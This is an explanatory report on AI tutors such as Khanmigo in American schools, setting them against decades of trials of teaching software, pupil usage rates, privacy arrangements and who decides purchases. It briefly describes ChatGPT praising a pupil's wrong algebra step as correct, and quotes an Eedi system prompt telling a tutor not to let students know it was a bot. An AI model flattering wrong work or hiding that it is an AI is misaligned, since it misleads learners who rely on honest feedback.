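# Lessons from past education technology failures for deploying AI tutors in schools

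## What is an AI tutor, and what does a school commit to when it adopts one?

An AI tutor is software built on a large language model (LLM) that converses with a pupil to help with schoolwork. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that generates a reply to whatever a user gives it, so a pupil can ask about fractions or the causes of a war in ordinary words and get an explanation, a hint or another question. The best-known AI tutor in American schools is Khanmigo, which the nonprofit Khan Academy released as a limited pilot in March 2023. About a year later, *Scaling AI in Education* (Jansepar, 2024), a talk by Khan Academy's director of AI, put Khanmigo's paying users at about 200,000 learners and teachers. Half of them had access through districts, the local public bodies that run schools in the United States and sign most software contracts.

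States have since bought access in bulk. K-12 Dive, a trade news site, reported that 170,000 Arizona pupils were using Khanmigo by October 2025. That was 16% of the state's public school enrolment. The site also reported that the state had contributed $1.5 million in 2024. New Hampshire signed the first statewide contract, worth $2.3 million and covering grades 5 to 12, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New Hampshire opens free AI pilot for educators and students*. Maryland's two-year pilot was far smaller, with 4,350 pupil licences.

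For decades, schools have bought software sold as a way to teach each child individually. Many of those projects taught little, went unused or collapsed once parents, auditors or courts examined them. Some parts of the arrangement are new with LLM tutors, and how much of that record applies to them depends on which parts those are.

### From the pupil's message to the reply

Before a pupil's message reaches the model behind an AI tutor, the vendor (the company or nonprofit that supplies the software) adds hidden instructions, which engineers call a system prompt. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) includes one in full. Eedi is a British mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model tuned for teaching. When a pupil aged 13 to 15 got a multiple-choice question wrong, Eedi's software filled in a template with the pupil's first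 name, year group and predicted quiz score, the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The template also contained instructions to keep sentences short, use British English, ask one question at a time, not give the answer and not let students know that the tutor was a bot. (The researchers had told pupils beforehand that their tutors might use AI.) The software sent all of this to Google's model, which returned a draft reply.

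The model writes that draft by predicting the most likely next words from patterns in its training text, as Khan Academy's *How do the Large Language Models powering Khanmigo work?* explains. This process doesn't check the arithmetic, so vendors add steps. In the version of Khanmigo that Jansepar described, one call to the model works out how the pupil probably reached the wrong answer and what the right path would have been. A second call uses that diagnosis to decide what to say. A calculator or a small computer program does the sums. Jansepar said that separating the diagnosis from the reply had improved accuracy substantially, but gave no figure.

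The last part is some kind of filter. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) describes a gateway that applies the classroom's rules, such as "no direct answers" on graded work, before the pupil sees anything. According to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*, Khanmigo scans conversations for unsafe or inappropriate content and emails an adult linked to the child's account when it finds some. Khanmigo also caps daily use, because long sessions tend to get repetitive or drift off the schoolwork.

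In the Eedi trial, seventeen qualified teachers read every draft the AI wrote before it went out, and they sent 74.4% of them unchanged. Khanmigo's replies go straight to the pupil, so the trial's safety record doesn't automatically apply to it. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from a Stanford University programme that studies tutoring, sorts products by how much humans are involved: human tutors with AI helping in the background, AI tutors with a human supervising, and AI alone. A school that says it is adopting "AI tutoring" could mean any of the three. There is less evidence for the products with less human involvement.

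A model can also fail to follow the hidden instructions, which are requests written in English. AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* recounts that Khan Academy's early prompts used capital letters and warned the model that the fate of the world depended on its not giving away the answer. OpenAI also built ChatGPT's tutoring setting from written instructions, and its *Introducing study mode* (2025) acknowledges "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". Students can switch that setting off mid-conversation, which limits how much it can help a pupil who just wants the answer.

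### Who sees the conversation

A district that signs with one vendor also relies on the other companies that vendor uses. Khan Academy publishes a list of thirteen outside firms and services that regularly process its users' personal data. Some have little to do with tutoring, such as Stripe, which takes payments. Five supply AI features: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models. Another firm turns text into speech. Khan Academy can change the list at any time by posting an update.

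The model provider's terms determine what it does with the text. OpenAI does not train on data that other companies' software sends to its models unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days to watch for abuse, or longer if the law requires. A customer can apply for "zero data retention", which, if OpenAI approves it, excludes the text from those logs, with some exceptions. The customer here is the vendor, so a district that wants zero retention has to get it into the vendor's contract and then mostly trust the vendor to comply. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, says it holds signed attestations of zero retention from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Documents like these are probably about the best evidence a district can get.

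*ITAS* (2026) points out that tutoring chats are harder to anonymise than grades, because what a pupil asked, or admitted not understanding, can identify the pupil even without a name. Khan Academy sensibly tells users to leave names, schools and personal details out of their messages, but I wouldn't expect a ten-year-old to follow that advice.

 

Vendors can also add such details themselves, as Eedi's template did with first names.

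Adults at school and at home can read the chats too. Khan Academy shows every child's history to parents and, where relevant, to teachers and administrators. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for children, wrote in its review that "there is no student privacy on Khanmigo". The access is deliberate because adult oversight is the main safety feature. The school therefore has to make sure that someone reads the email alerts about distressed pupils.

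### How this differs from older tutoring software

Before LLMs, the ambitious form of teaching software was the intelligent tutoring system, which follows hand-built rules about a subject and tracks what the pupil knows. Such an algebra tutor might have a rule for each legitimate step in solving an equation and each common mistake, and continually estimate which skills the pupil has mastered. Burns (2026) notes in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* that these systems struggle with questions outside their set pathways. An LLM can discuss any topic, however the pupil phrases the question, and nobody has to write its hints in advance.

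An LLM on its own does not keep an explicit record of what the pupil knows. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM with a much smaller, specialised program at predicting from a pupil's past answers whether the next one will be right. The specialised program scored 0.83, meaning that given one answer that turned out right and one that turned out wrong, it ranked them correctly 83% of the time; guessing would score 0.5. The LLM's score was about 6% lower, even after nearly 198 hours of extra training. This is a reason for caution about LLMs working alone, but a vendor can run a separate program to track mastery and feed the results to the LLM, and Hooshyar and colleagues recommend a combination of that sort.

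LLM tutors also make different kinds of mistakes from older systems. A faulty rule in an older system produces the same error every time, so someone can find it and fix it. An LLM may make an error in one conversation and not in the next, and sound equally confident in both. Jansepar showed ChatGPT praising a pupil's incorrect algebra step as correct, which is arguably worse for a learner than no feedback. Such errors can be rare. The Eedi teachers found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, but that model had been given the question and an explanation of the pupil's mistake. The LearnLM Team also cautions that the result offers limited evidence about subjects like history or literature, where answers are less clear-cut.

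Unlike a textbook, an AI tutor may keep its name while the model behind it changes, so a district that adopts one on good evidence may not get the version researchers tested. The Eedi trial ran in May and June 2025 on a version of LearnLM derived from Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the paper came out that December, it recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone building a similar system. Khan Academy tracks tutoring accuracy on a dashboard as models and prompts change, though in 2024 Jansepar acknowledged that some activities, such as chatting with a historical figure, could have no test cases.

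### Who decides

State and local officials share authority over American schools. State legislatures set budgets and sometimes mandate programs, as in a Virginia law of April 2026 that requires a pilot including AI tutoring. State superintendents propose spending, and state boards may vote on it. In Louisiana, officials planned to spend around $1 million of federal money on accounts for Khanmigo and two other AI products, subject to a board vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Louisiana schools to spend nearly $6M on AI tools, tutoring*. The country also has some 13,000 school districts, most with an elected board that approves contracts and hires a superintendent. New York City gives its mayor much of this power, and the mayor announced a pause on pupils' use of AI through eighth grade, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

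Teachers decide whether a product gets any class time, and vendors decide who can use it. Khan Academy admits under-18s to Khanmigo only through a district partnership, a parent's linked account or a teacher's writing assignment, so a parent can give a child access at home even if the school has made no decision about it. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Schools spend big on AI, but struggle to know what’s worth buying* that the work of vetting products falls largely on districts. Small districts have few people to do it.

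Where a national ministry runs the school system, one decision can reach every classroom. Estonia's AI Leap programme mandates AI across its schools, and South Korea's education ministry pushed AI textbooks nationally. A ministry has the resources to test a product properly once, which is an advantage over thousands of districts each testing it badly, but its mistakes can also affect every school.

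Two federal privacy laws affect all the American decisions. FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, lets parents inspect their children's education records and generally bars schools that take federal money from sharing those records without a parent's written consent. Schools use one of the law's exceptions to share records with vendors. The Department of Education enforces FERPA. COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, requires online services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. It applies to companies rather than schools, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

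### How to read a trial

Much of the argument about school software depends on randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign pupils, classes or schools to use a product or not. The Eedi trial randomly assigned 74 pupils to live tutoring and 91 to pre-written hints. Because the groups were formed at random, any later difference between them that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the tutoring rather than to keener pupils having chosen it.

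Researchers usually report that difference as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, a gain of 0.11 SD is 11 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The intention-to-treat effect averages over everyone offered the product, including pupils who never opened it. NSSA describes trials in two districts where 40% to 47% of pupils left to work independently never used the AI tutor. If 45% of pupils never log on and gain nothing, while the rest gain 0.20 SD, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.55 × 0.20, or 0.11 SD, which is the average gain across all the pupils the district pays for. Comparing users with non-users can overstate the product's effect because the two groups differ to begin with. K-12 Dive reported that, in the same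 research, pupils who used the tutor were more likely to be high achievers.

### Four kinds of failure

School software can fail in different ways that are easy to confuse. Sometimes pupils use it as intended but learn no more than they would have without it. In other cases, pupils do not use it. Indiana backed AI tutoring at 112 schools in 2023–24, but usage was lower than the schools had requested. The state attributed this partly to a quick launch and late vendor training, which better software would not have fixed.

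People can also lose trust in a product, whatever its effect on scores. This happened in New York and Los Angeles, where *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) traced the halts to campaigns by parents, teachers and community members. The contract or the company can fail too, because a vendor goes bankrupt, a purchase breaks the rules or the money runs out. New Hampshire paid for Khanmigo with federal pandemic relief, and its deal ran only to July 31, 2025. That end was planned, but a teacher who had rebuilt lessons around the tutor would have faced much the same problem as if the contract had failed.

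One failure can hide another. If hardly anyone logs on, a trial provides little evidence of whether the product could teach, and if parents stop a project in its first term, it produces no test scores.

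## Did earlier teaching software help pupils learn?

Some earlier teaching software helped pupils learn, by modest amounts. In the more successful American trials, pupils gained roughly 0.1 to 0.2 SD on mathematics tests, and in one Indian trial they gained more than a third of an SD. Many other products had no detectable effect in large randomised trials.

### The two-sigma promise

Promoters had expected far more. Thomas Edison predicted in 1922 that motion pictures would largely replace school textbooks within a few years. Tutoring software is often judged against a claim that Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, made in a 1984 essay called "The 2 Sigma Problem". Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, or sigmas, enough to move an average pupil to the 98th percentile. No school system could afford a tutor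 for every child, so he challenged educators to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted Khanmigo in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

*Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), by Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas, re-examines the original experiments, which Bloom's doctoral students Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke ran. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to ordinary class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", in which a whole class also got feedback and retests. After three weeks, the tutored pupils did score two SD above the ordinary classes. But they had studied probability or cartography, which Anania and Burke picked because the pupils knew nothing about them, and the test covered only that material. The tutored pupils also got extra quizzes and corrections and, by Burke's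 account, about an hour more teaching a week. Pupils in the mastery-learning classes gained about 1.1 SD without a tutor, which leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutoring.

Even 0.9 SD is far more than tutors achieve on the tests that schools care about. A 1982 review that von Hippel cites found average effects of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on broader standardised ones. A 2020 review of 96 studies found an average of 0.37 SD, and none of the studies reached 2 SD. Von Hippel considers about a third of an SD typical of intensive, well-run human tutoring, so a vendor who promises 2 SD from an AI tutor is promising several times that effect. Most other things schools try produce 0.1 SD or less, so software that reliably added 0.1 SD at a low price would be a good buy.

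### Sixteen products in American classrooms

In the No Child Left Behind Act, Congress told the US Department of Education to find out whether educational technology raised achievement. From 160 submissions, the department chose 16 products, all with at least some earlier evidence that they worked. Twelve had won or been nominated for awards. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) describes the trial that followed, which included 439 volunteer teachers at 132 schools in 33 districts, with more poverty than average. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned teachers to use a product or to teach as usual. Vendors trained the teachers who got the software and afterwards treated them much like ordinary customers. The other teachers could keep using whatever programs they already had, so the trial measured what a new purchase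 added to a normal classroom.

Earlier teaching software added very little to pupils' test scores. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) reports most of the 2004–05 scores on a scale from 1 to 99, with a national average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of about 21. First graders whose teachers had reading software averaged 50.2, against 49.5 for the rest, a difference of about 0.03 SD. The gap was smaller in fourth-grade reading (42.1 against 41.7) and slightly larger in sixth-grade mathematics (52.2 against 50.8). In algebra, pupils with the software answered 37.3% of the questions correctly and the others 38.1%. None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them.

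Yet 88% to 92% of the teachers said they would use the products again, so anyone who judged the products by asking teachers would have renewed the licences. The teachers may have had good reasons, since observers saw pupils practising more on their own while teachers helped individuals, which many teachers would prefer to lecturing.

Campuzano and colleagues also collected scores from a second cohort of pupils and reported on ten of the products separately. Only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading program, had a statistically significant positive effect, and that could be luck. Even if none of the ten had any effect, the chance of at least one showing a significant gain at the usual threshold would be a bit more than one in five.

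The study was also too small to measure each product's effect precisely. An average first grader using Destination Reading scored an estimated 1.91 points higher than without it, a move from the 50th to the 54th percentile, but the researchers could not distinguish that gain from zero. So the results are strong evidence against gains of anything like two standard deviations, but rather weak evidence that a given product had no effect.

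### Laptops in rural Peru

The One Laptop per Child programme supplied a cheap laptop, the XO, to pupils in 40 countries. Peru's government gave the laptops to rural primary schools, and Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, evaluated the results after 15 months in a randomised trial of 318 schools. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. Children used computers much more, at school and at home, but their mathematics and language scores did not improve. An earlier version of the paper (2012) had reported some gains in general cognitive skills.

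Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, used about ten years of records from 531 schools to test whether 15 months had been too short for teachers to work out what to do with the laptops. They ruled out gains above 0.05 SD on national second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016. Pupils were no more likely to finish secondary school or enrol in a university, and the early cognitive gains did not show up in the later tests. The government also gave some laptops to the comparison schools, which could have hidden a benefit, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in access was widest.

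The evidence that the laptops did lasting harm has weakened between drafts. The abstract of *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2024) reported significant negative effects on completing primary and secondary education. In Cueto and colleagues' 2025 version, those effects were no longer significant, though slightly fewer pupils moved up a grade each year.

A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools suggests why the programme had so little effect. The plan included 40 hours of teacher training, and teachers in the programme were 35 percentage points more likely than the others to have received some. However, their digital skills were no better, and classroom use of the XO laptops had risen only a little. Children were taking the laptops home, where they got better at using them but improved at little else.

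### Cognitive Tutor's two different years

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, from Carnegie Learning, is much more like today's AI tutors. It is an intelligent tutoring system that normally moves pupils to the next section once they have mastered the current one, and it comes with a textbook and a weekly plan. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) describes three days a week of teacher-led lessons and two on the software, with four days of training for teachers.

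Cognitive Tutor was one of the nine products with no significant effect in Campuzano and colleagues' report. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, then tested it in a much bigger trial, funded by a federal grant of about $6 million. RAND matched similar schools among 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, then randomly chose which would adopt the Cognitive Tutor course. Each school took part for two years, with a new set of pupils in the second.

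*The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017; Pane led the trial) reports an estimated effect in high schools of −0.10 SD in the first year, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.10, so the course may have done nothing or even set pupils back. In the second year the estimate was 0.22 SD, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.42. In middle schools the estimate rose from −0.03 to 0.19 SD, but the later figure is so uncertain that it could also be due to chance. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a gain of about 0.2 SD would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. That is a large effect for a curriculum, though the data are also consistent with a tiny one.

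In the second year, when Cognitive Tutor worked, pupils used it less than in the first and followed its designers' plan less closely. This is evidence against the natural guess that results improved because teachers had learned to run the course as intended. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, examined the software's logs for 18 of the high schools and found that the median pupil spent 33 hours on it in the first year and 24 in the second. Schools in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan had also asked for customised versions, often to match state standards or test dates, so many pupils met the topics in a different order. The share of sections that pupils finished by mastering every skill fell from about 85% to 81%.

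Israni and colleagues suggest that teachers may have become better at giving software time to the pupils who would benefit from it. The customised order may also have fitted the rest of the course better. But some teachers moved pupils out of a section before they had mastered it, and *Mastery Learning in Practice* estimates that these pupils scored about 0.15 SD lower than similar classmates. Teachers probably moved pupils who were already struggling, which would explain part of the gap, and the researchers could not rule out that it explains a lot.

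The federal study partly supports giving a product a second year. Among teachers who stayed in the study, algebra software had a significantly better effect in the second year than in the first. But reading software showed no significant change, and sixth-grade mathematics software did significantly worse.

### Homework in Maine and North Carolina

Maine has given every middle-school pupil a laptop since 2001, but there is limited evidence that this raised mathematics scores. Roschelle, Feng and colleagues ran a trial there of ASSISTments, a free website for mathematics homework, with 2,850 seventh graders in 43 schools (*Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, 2016). Pupils in both groups had laptops, so the trial could test what the software added.

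ASSISTments changed little about school. Undergraduates typed in homework problems from the schools' existing textbooks, and teachers still chose which problems to set and how many. When a pupil entered an answer, the site immediately showed whether it was right and, for some problems, offered hints. Before the next lesson, the teacher could open a grid showing how each pupil did on each problem, along with the common wrong answers. Trainers coached teachers to spend their homework review on the problems that many pupils had missed. Teachers could also assign extra practice on one skill, which continued until a pupil got, say, three problems in a row right.

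*How big is that?* (Roschelle, Murphy and colleagues, 2017) reports a gain of 0.18 SD on a standardised end-of-year test, about half of what an average human tutoring programme achieves. If the program had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

A second trial followed in North Carolina, with 63 schools and 9,073 pupils. Teachers had a warm-up year and coaching, according to Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*, but COVID-19 closures then interrupted the main study year. Even so, Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments, an Online Study Tool* reports a gain of 0.10 SD on the state mathematics test at the end of eighth grade, a year after pupils stopped using the program. Gains from school programmes often fade within a year, so this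 result is more impressive than a gain of 0.10 SD would otherwise be.

ASSISTments also cost less than $100 a pupil. Von Hippel's Education Next article describes a Chicago programme in which trained tutors taught two pupils at a time for 45 minutes a day. It raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD and cost $3,500 to $4,300 a pupil. Even using the tutoring programme's largest gain and lowest cost, ASSISTments produced about nine times as much gain per dollar. This ratio is rough because the tests and timing differ. A child who is far behind may also need the larger gain from tutoring, whatever it costs.

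The North Carolina replication was not wholly independent, because Mingyu Feng, who led it, had also worked on the Maine trial. The Institute of Education Sciences notes that lower-performing pupils gained more in Maine, while Arnold Ventures reports suggestive evidence that higher-performing pupils gained more in North Carolina. These mixed results don't support buying ASSISTments to close gaps between pupils.

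### After-school lessons in Delhi

The largest gains came from Mindspark, a program that adjusts its lessons to each pupil. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) studied an after-school programme in Delhi that used it. A lottery decided which of the 619 pupils (J-PAL, *Disrupting Education?*) in the trial would get a voucher to cover the cost. After four and a half months, the winners were 0.37 SD ahead of the losers in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi. These are intention-to-treat effects, which count all winners regardless of attendance. The paper estimates that 90 days of attendance would raise mathematics scores by 0.6 SD.

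This is as good as an average human tutoring programme, and few kinds of school software have come close to it. The setting helps explain the result, as Muralidharan and colleagues found that pupils in these schools were several grade levels behind and that the gap grew with every grade. A child who cannot yet divide gets little from a lesson on algebra, but Mindspark gave each child work at the level that child had reached. Pupils without the vouchers learned close to nothing over the period, according to a 2016 draft of the paper. All pupils gained about the same amount from Mindspark in absolute terms, but for the weakest this was a far bigger improvement relative to what they learned from school alone.

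### What separates the successes from the failures?

The cases differ in what pupils worked on, who chose the work and when they did it.

| Programme | Effect on scores | What pupils worked on | Who set the work | When they used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal study, 16 products | None significant in the first year | Tutorials, practice and quizzes | Software and teacher | Mostly in class |
| One Laptop per Child, Peru | None; gains above 0.05 SD ruled out | No set course | Nobody in particular | Mostly at home |
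| Cognitive Tutor, high schools | −0.10 SD (not significant), then 0.22 SD | A full algebra course | Software, with teacher overrides | Two class days a week |
| ASSISTments | 0.18 SD in Maine, 0.10 SD in North Carolina | Textbook homework and skill practice | Teacher | Homework time |
| Mindspark, Delhi | 0.37 SD in mathematics, 0.23 SD in Hindi | Lessons at each pupil's level | Software | After-school sessions |

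**Hardware without teaching content.** There was little sign that Maine's laptops had improved mathematics results until researchers added ASSISTments and trained the teachers. The comparison pupils also had laptops, so the laptops can't account for the gain. Schools that buy devices without teaching content therefore have good reason to worry. But all 16 products in the federal study came with teaching content, so a rule against buying hardware without it would have ruled out Peru's laptop purchase but approved every one of those products.

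Teacher control alone doesn't seem to explain which programs helped pupils learn. Teachers chose the homework in ASSISTments, and Cognitive Tutor did better once schools had begun rearranging it. But teachers in the federal study could also use the software however they liked, or stop using it, and their pupils made no measurable gains. Mindspark, which had the largest effect of all, selected the work itself. ASSISTments gave teachers something more specific than control, a one-page grid they could read at a glance just before deciding which problems to go over, a decision they had to make anyway. An AI tutor produces long conversations, and a teacher with several classes can't read them all before the next lesson. A vendor hoping for a similar effect would probably need to summarise them in something like that grid.

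**Protected time** may explain some of the gains, but the term covers both extra teaching hours and a regular slot in the day. Mindspark gave pupils extra hours of instruction, and pupils who lost the lottery got no equivalent sessions, so some of the gain may come from more teaching rather than better software. Cueto and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast Peru's laptops with after-school programmes that add guided learning time. ASSISTments needed no extra hours because it used the regular time already given to homework. More minutes also did not reliably lead to more learning. In the federal study, average use among first graders fell from 2,556 minutes a year to 1,182 with no significant change in the effect on scores. Still, pupils can't learn from software they never open, and low use was common enough to need a separate explanation.

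The Delhi results are strong evidence for matching software to each pupil's level. The American evidence is less clear. ASSISTments worked even though it mostly gave a whole class the same textbook problems, while Cognitive Tutor adapted to each pupil in both years studied and worked in only one. Sales and Pane even found signs that Cognitive Tutor was most helpful to pupils who often failed to master a section, though their estimates were uncertain and those pupils differed from the rest in other ways. I think matching the level helps most where ordinary lessons are far too hard for the pupil. An AI tutor that only helped with homework would not solve that problem, because the homework is too hard as well.

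Teachers may also need a year of practice with a program before it helps pupils. Cognitive Tutor helped only in its second year, and both ASSISTments trials measured pupils after teachers had used the program for a year. Mindspark worked in less than five months, but it ran outside the school day and did not depend on classroom teachers changing their habits. Peru's schools had years to adjust to their laptops and still gained little from them, so extra time helps only if schools have a way of using the technology that can improve with practice.

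### Why failures alone mislead

In the second year of RAND's trial, teachers followed the course's design less closely than in the first, but pupils did better. If the trial had ended after one year, investigators would have found a slightly negative effect and seen in the logs that teachers were moving pupils on before they had mastered the material. The investigators could then have persuasively blamed the result on teachers not following the design.

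Studying only failures can be misleading, because a feature found in all of them may also be found in successful projects. In the federal study, at least 94% of teachers at each grade level attended training, and most felt well prepared at the end of it, although lack of training is a popular explanation for disappointing software. Technical problems were common in that study but mostly minor. To find out whether training or technical problems matter, researchers need to compare failures with successes, preferably ones that are similar in other respects, as with Maine before and after ASSISTments.

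Looking only at successful programs would be just as misleading. ASSISTments and Mindspark are famous because their trials succeeded, and with so few cases it is easy to find a shared trait that may not explain their success. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* points out that experiments with school technology in developing countries have produced gains, no effect and losses. The federal study is useful because the department chose its products before anyone knew the results. But companies had volunteered, and reviewers had screened out products with no evidence behind them, so the average program on sale at the time was probably no better than the tested ones that showed no gain.

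## Why did most pupils barely use the software their schools bought?

In most schools, using the software was largely up to the pupil, and few chose to do extra mathematics or reading. Pupils practised much more where schools set aside time and an adult made sure they used it. Getting pupils to talk to an AI tutor has been harder, and many who log on every week still ignore the tutor.

### One pupil in twenty

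In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt, a senior adviser at the education nonprofit XQ Institute, collected results for four popular mathematics programs. The reported gains were 0.26 SD for Khan Academy (from its own researchers), 0.20 SD for DreamBox (from a Harvard study), 0.22 SD for i-Ready and 0.14 SD for IXL. These are good results for a school program, but each figure covers only pupils who used the program as recommended. For Khan Academy that meant at least 30 minutes a week, and only 4.7% of pupils in its 99-district study used it that much. Horn (2024), in *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math*, puts the share at roughly 5% in all four studies.

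If 5% of pupils gain 0.20 SD and the rest gain nothing, the average gain across all the pupils a district pays for is 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01 SD. Light users presumably learn something from ten minutes of practice, but even if the other 95% gained 0.02 SD each, the average would be only about 0.03 SD. This would help explain why these programs have had so little visible effect on national mathematics results, even though so many American pupils have them.

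Holt also points out a gap in the federal rules. Low-performing schools that spend Title I money must choose programs with evidence from at least 300 pupils, but the rules set no minimum for the share of all pupils those 300 must represent, so they could be the keenest 300 out of 6,000.

### Good software or keen pupils?

Even the 0.20 SD estimate may be too high, because the pupils who log on for half an hour every week tend to be the ones who do their homework. Even without the program, they would probably outscore their classmates. Comparing pupils with similar earlier scores helps, but two pupils with the same score last year can differ in how hard they work this year.

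Heavy users do seem to differ from other pupils. Holt's Education Next article cites a study of Zearn, another mathematics program, in Washington, DC, where the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to come from richer parts of the city. Khan Academy's study found no particular pattern across groups of pupils, though demographic data wouldn't necessarily reveal differences in motivation. The Harvard study found that DreamBox use depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences. That weakens the idea that heavy users are simply keen children, but it raises another problem, because a teacher who gets a whole class to practise every week may well be better at teaching in general.

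Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* describes one way around this. Researchers followed pupils who moved between low-use and high-use classrooms, and found that they scored better when they were in a high-use classroom. Comparing pupils with themselves rules out their lasting traits as the explanation, but differences between teachers could still affect the scores. Khan Academy argues that the researchers' checks make this unlikely.

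*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives the study's estimate as 0.0047 SD per hour of practice. (Philip Oreopoulos also co-wrote the study.) Half an hour a week over a 36-week school year is 18 hours, which would produce a gain of about 0.08 SD, less than a third of the 0.26 SD that Khan Academy had reported for pupils who met its recommendation. The comparison is rough, because some of those pupils will have practised for much longer than half an hour a week, but it suggests that keener pupils or better teachers account for a good part of the larger gain.

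### A reading tutor that children rarely opened

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human helper could get children to use an AI reading tutor more. Its two randomised trials included 355 children, most from poor families. One district offered the tutor to grades 1 to 5 in after-school programmes, and the other offered it to grades 1 to 3 during the school day. Children were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The platform's provider said pupils typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

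The researchers randomly assigned some children to use the AI tutor alone and others to use it in small groups with a human tutor. The human tutors were after-school staff in one district and middle-school pupils who were doing well in English in the other. They didn't teach reading. They checked in with the children for about ten minutes, encouraged them through fifteen minutes on the platform, sorted out technical problems and ended with a short reflection. These children had half as much time for the software as those working alone, so the human help could easily have reduced use.

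| | After-school district | School-day district |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who ever used the AI tutor | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Average use among all children working alone | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Average use in weeks when they used it | 13.2 minutes | 25.8 minutes |
| Added by a human tutor | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Extra stories read with a human tutor | 0.20 a week | 0.92 a week |
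| Effect of a human tutor on reading scores | −0.05 SD (not significant) | −0.13 SD (not significant) |

The paper's 13 and 26 minutes are weekly totals, although Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* gives them as time "in a session". The totals leave out weeks when a child did not use the platform. Children working alone used it in only about four weeks, on average, of programmes that ran for 14 to 31 weeks.

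Human tutors increased use, although the one-minute gain after school was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They did not make children more likely to log on. Over the whole programme, they added about 22 minutes of practice per child in the after-school district and 98 in the other, too little to expect a measurable rise in reading scores. As Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." Every child in the trials had access to the AI tutor, so even with full use, the comparison would have shown what the human tutors added, not how well the AI taught reading.

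The averages don't show how much use differed between two schools in the same district. At one, 132 children working alone averaged 3.2 minutes a week. At the other, 13 children working alone averaged 18.3 minutes, and 12 with a human tutor averaged 27.4, close to the provider's recommendation. The second school's figures are uncertain because they cover only 25 children. But both schools had the same software and instructions, so the difference probably comes from how each school ran the sessions.

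Robinson and colleagues do not know why so many children stayed off the platform. Teachers may have given them other work, which Robinson acknowledged might also have been useful. If it was, the children's time was not wasted, even though the licence was.

### Khanmigo's low use and its redesign

Khan Academy has been unusually open about a similar problem with Khanmigo. Its post *Learning in the Open* reports more than 108 million interactions since 2023, and an average of 269,000 each weekday, but acknowledges that only around 15% of pupils with access to Khanmigo engage with it. In a Chalkbeat interview that appears in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Sal Khan said, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." A district should ask vendors what percentage of pupils with access use the product, because a widely available product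 can have a huge number of interactions even if only a small share of those pupils use it.

The most detailed evidence comes from a two-year trial that Oreopoulos and Low ran in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in conditions that favoured use. Pupils who were behind in mathematics worked on Khan Academy during remedial sessions already on the timetable, with a teacher in the room and Khanmigo one click away. They practised for about 30 minutes a week, roughly what Khan Academy recommends.

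The researchers matched 563 pupils' messages from the second year to records of their exercises. About 96% of these pupils had messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor ought to be most useful.

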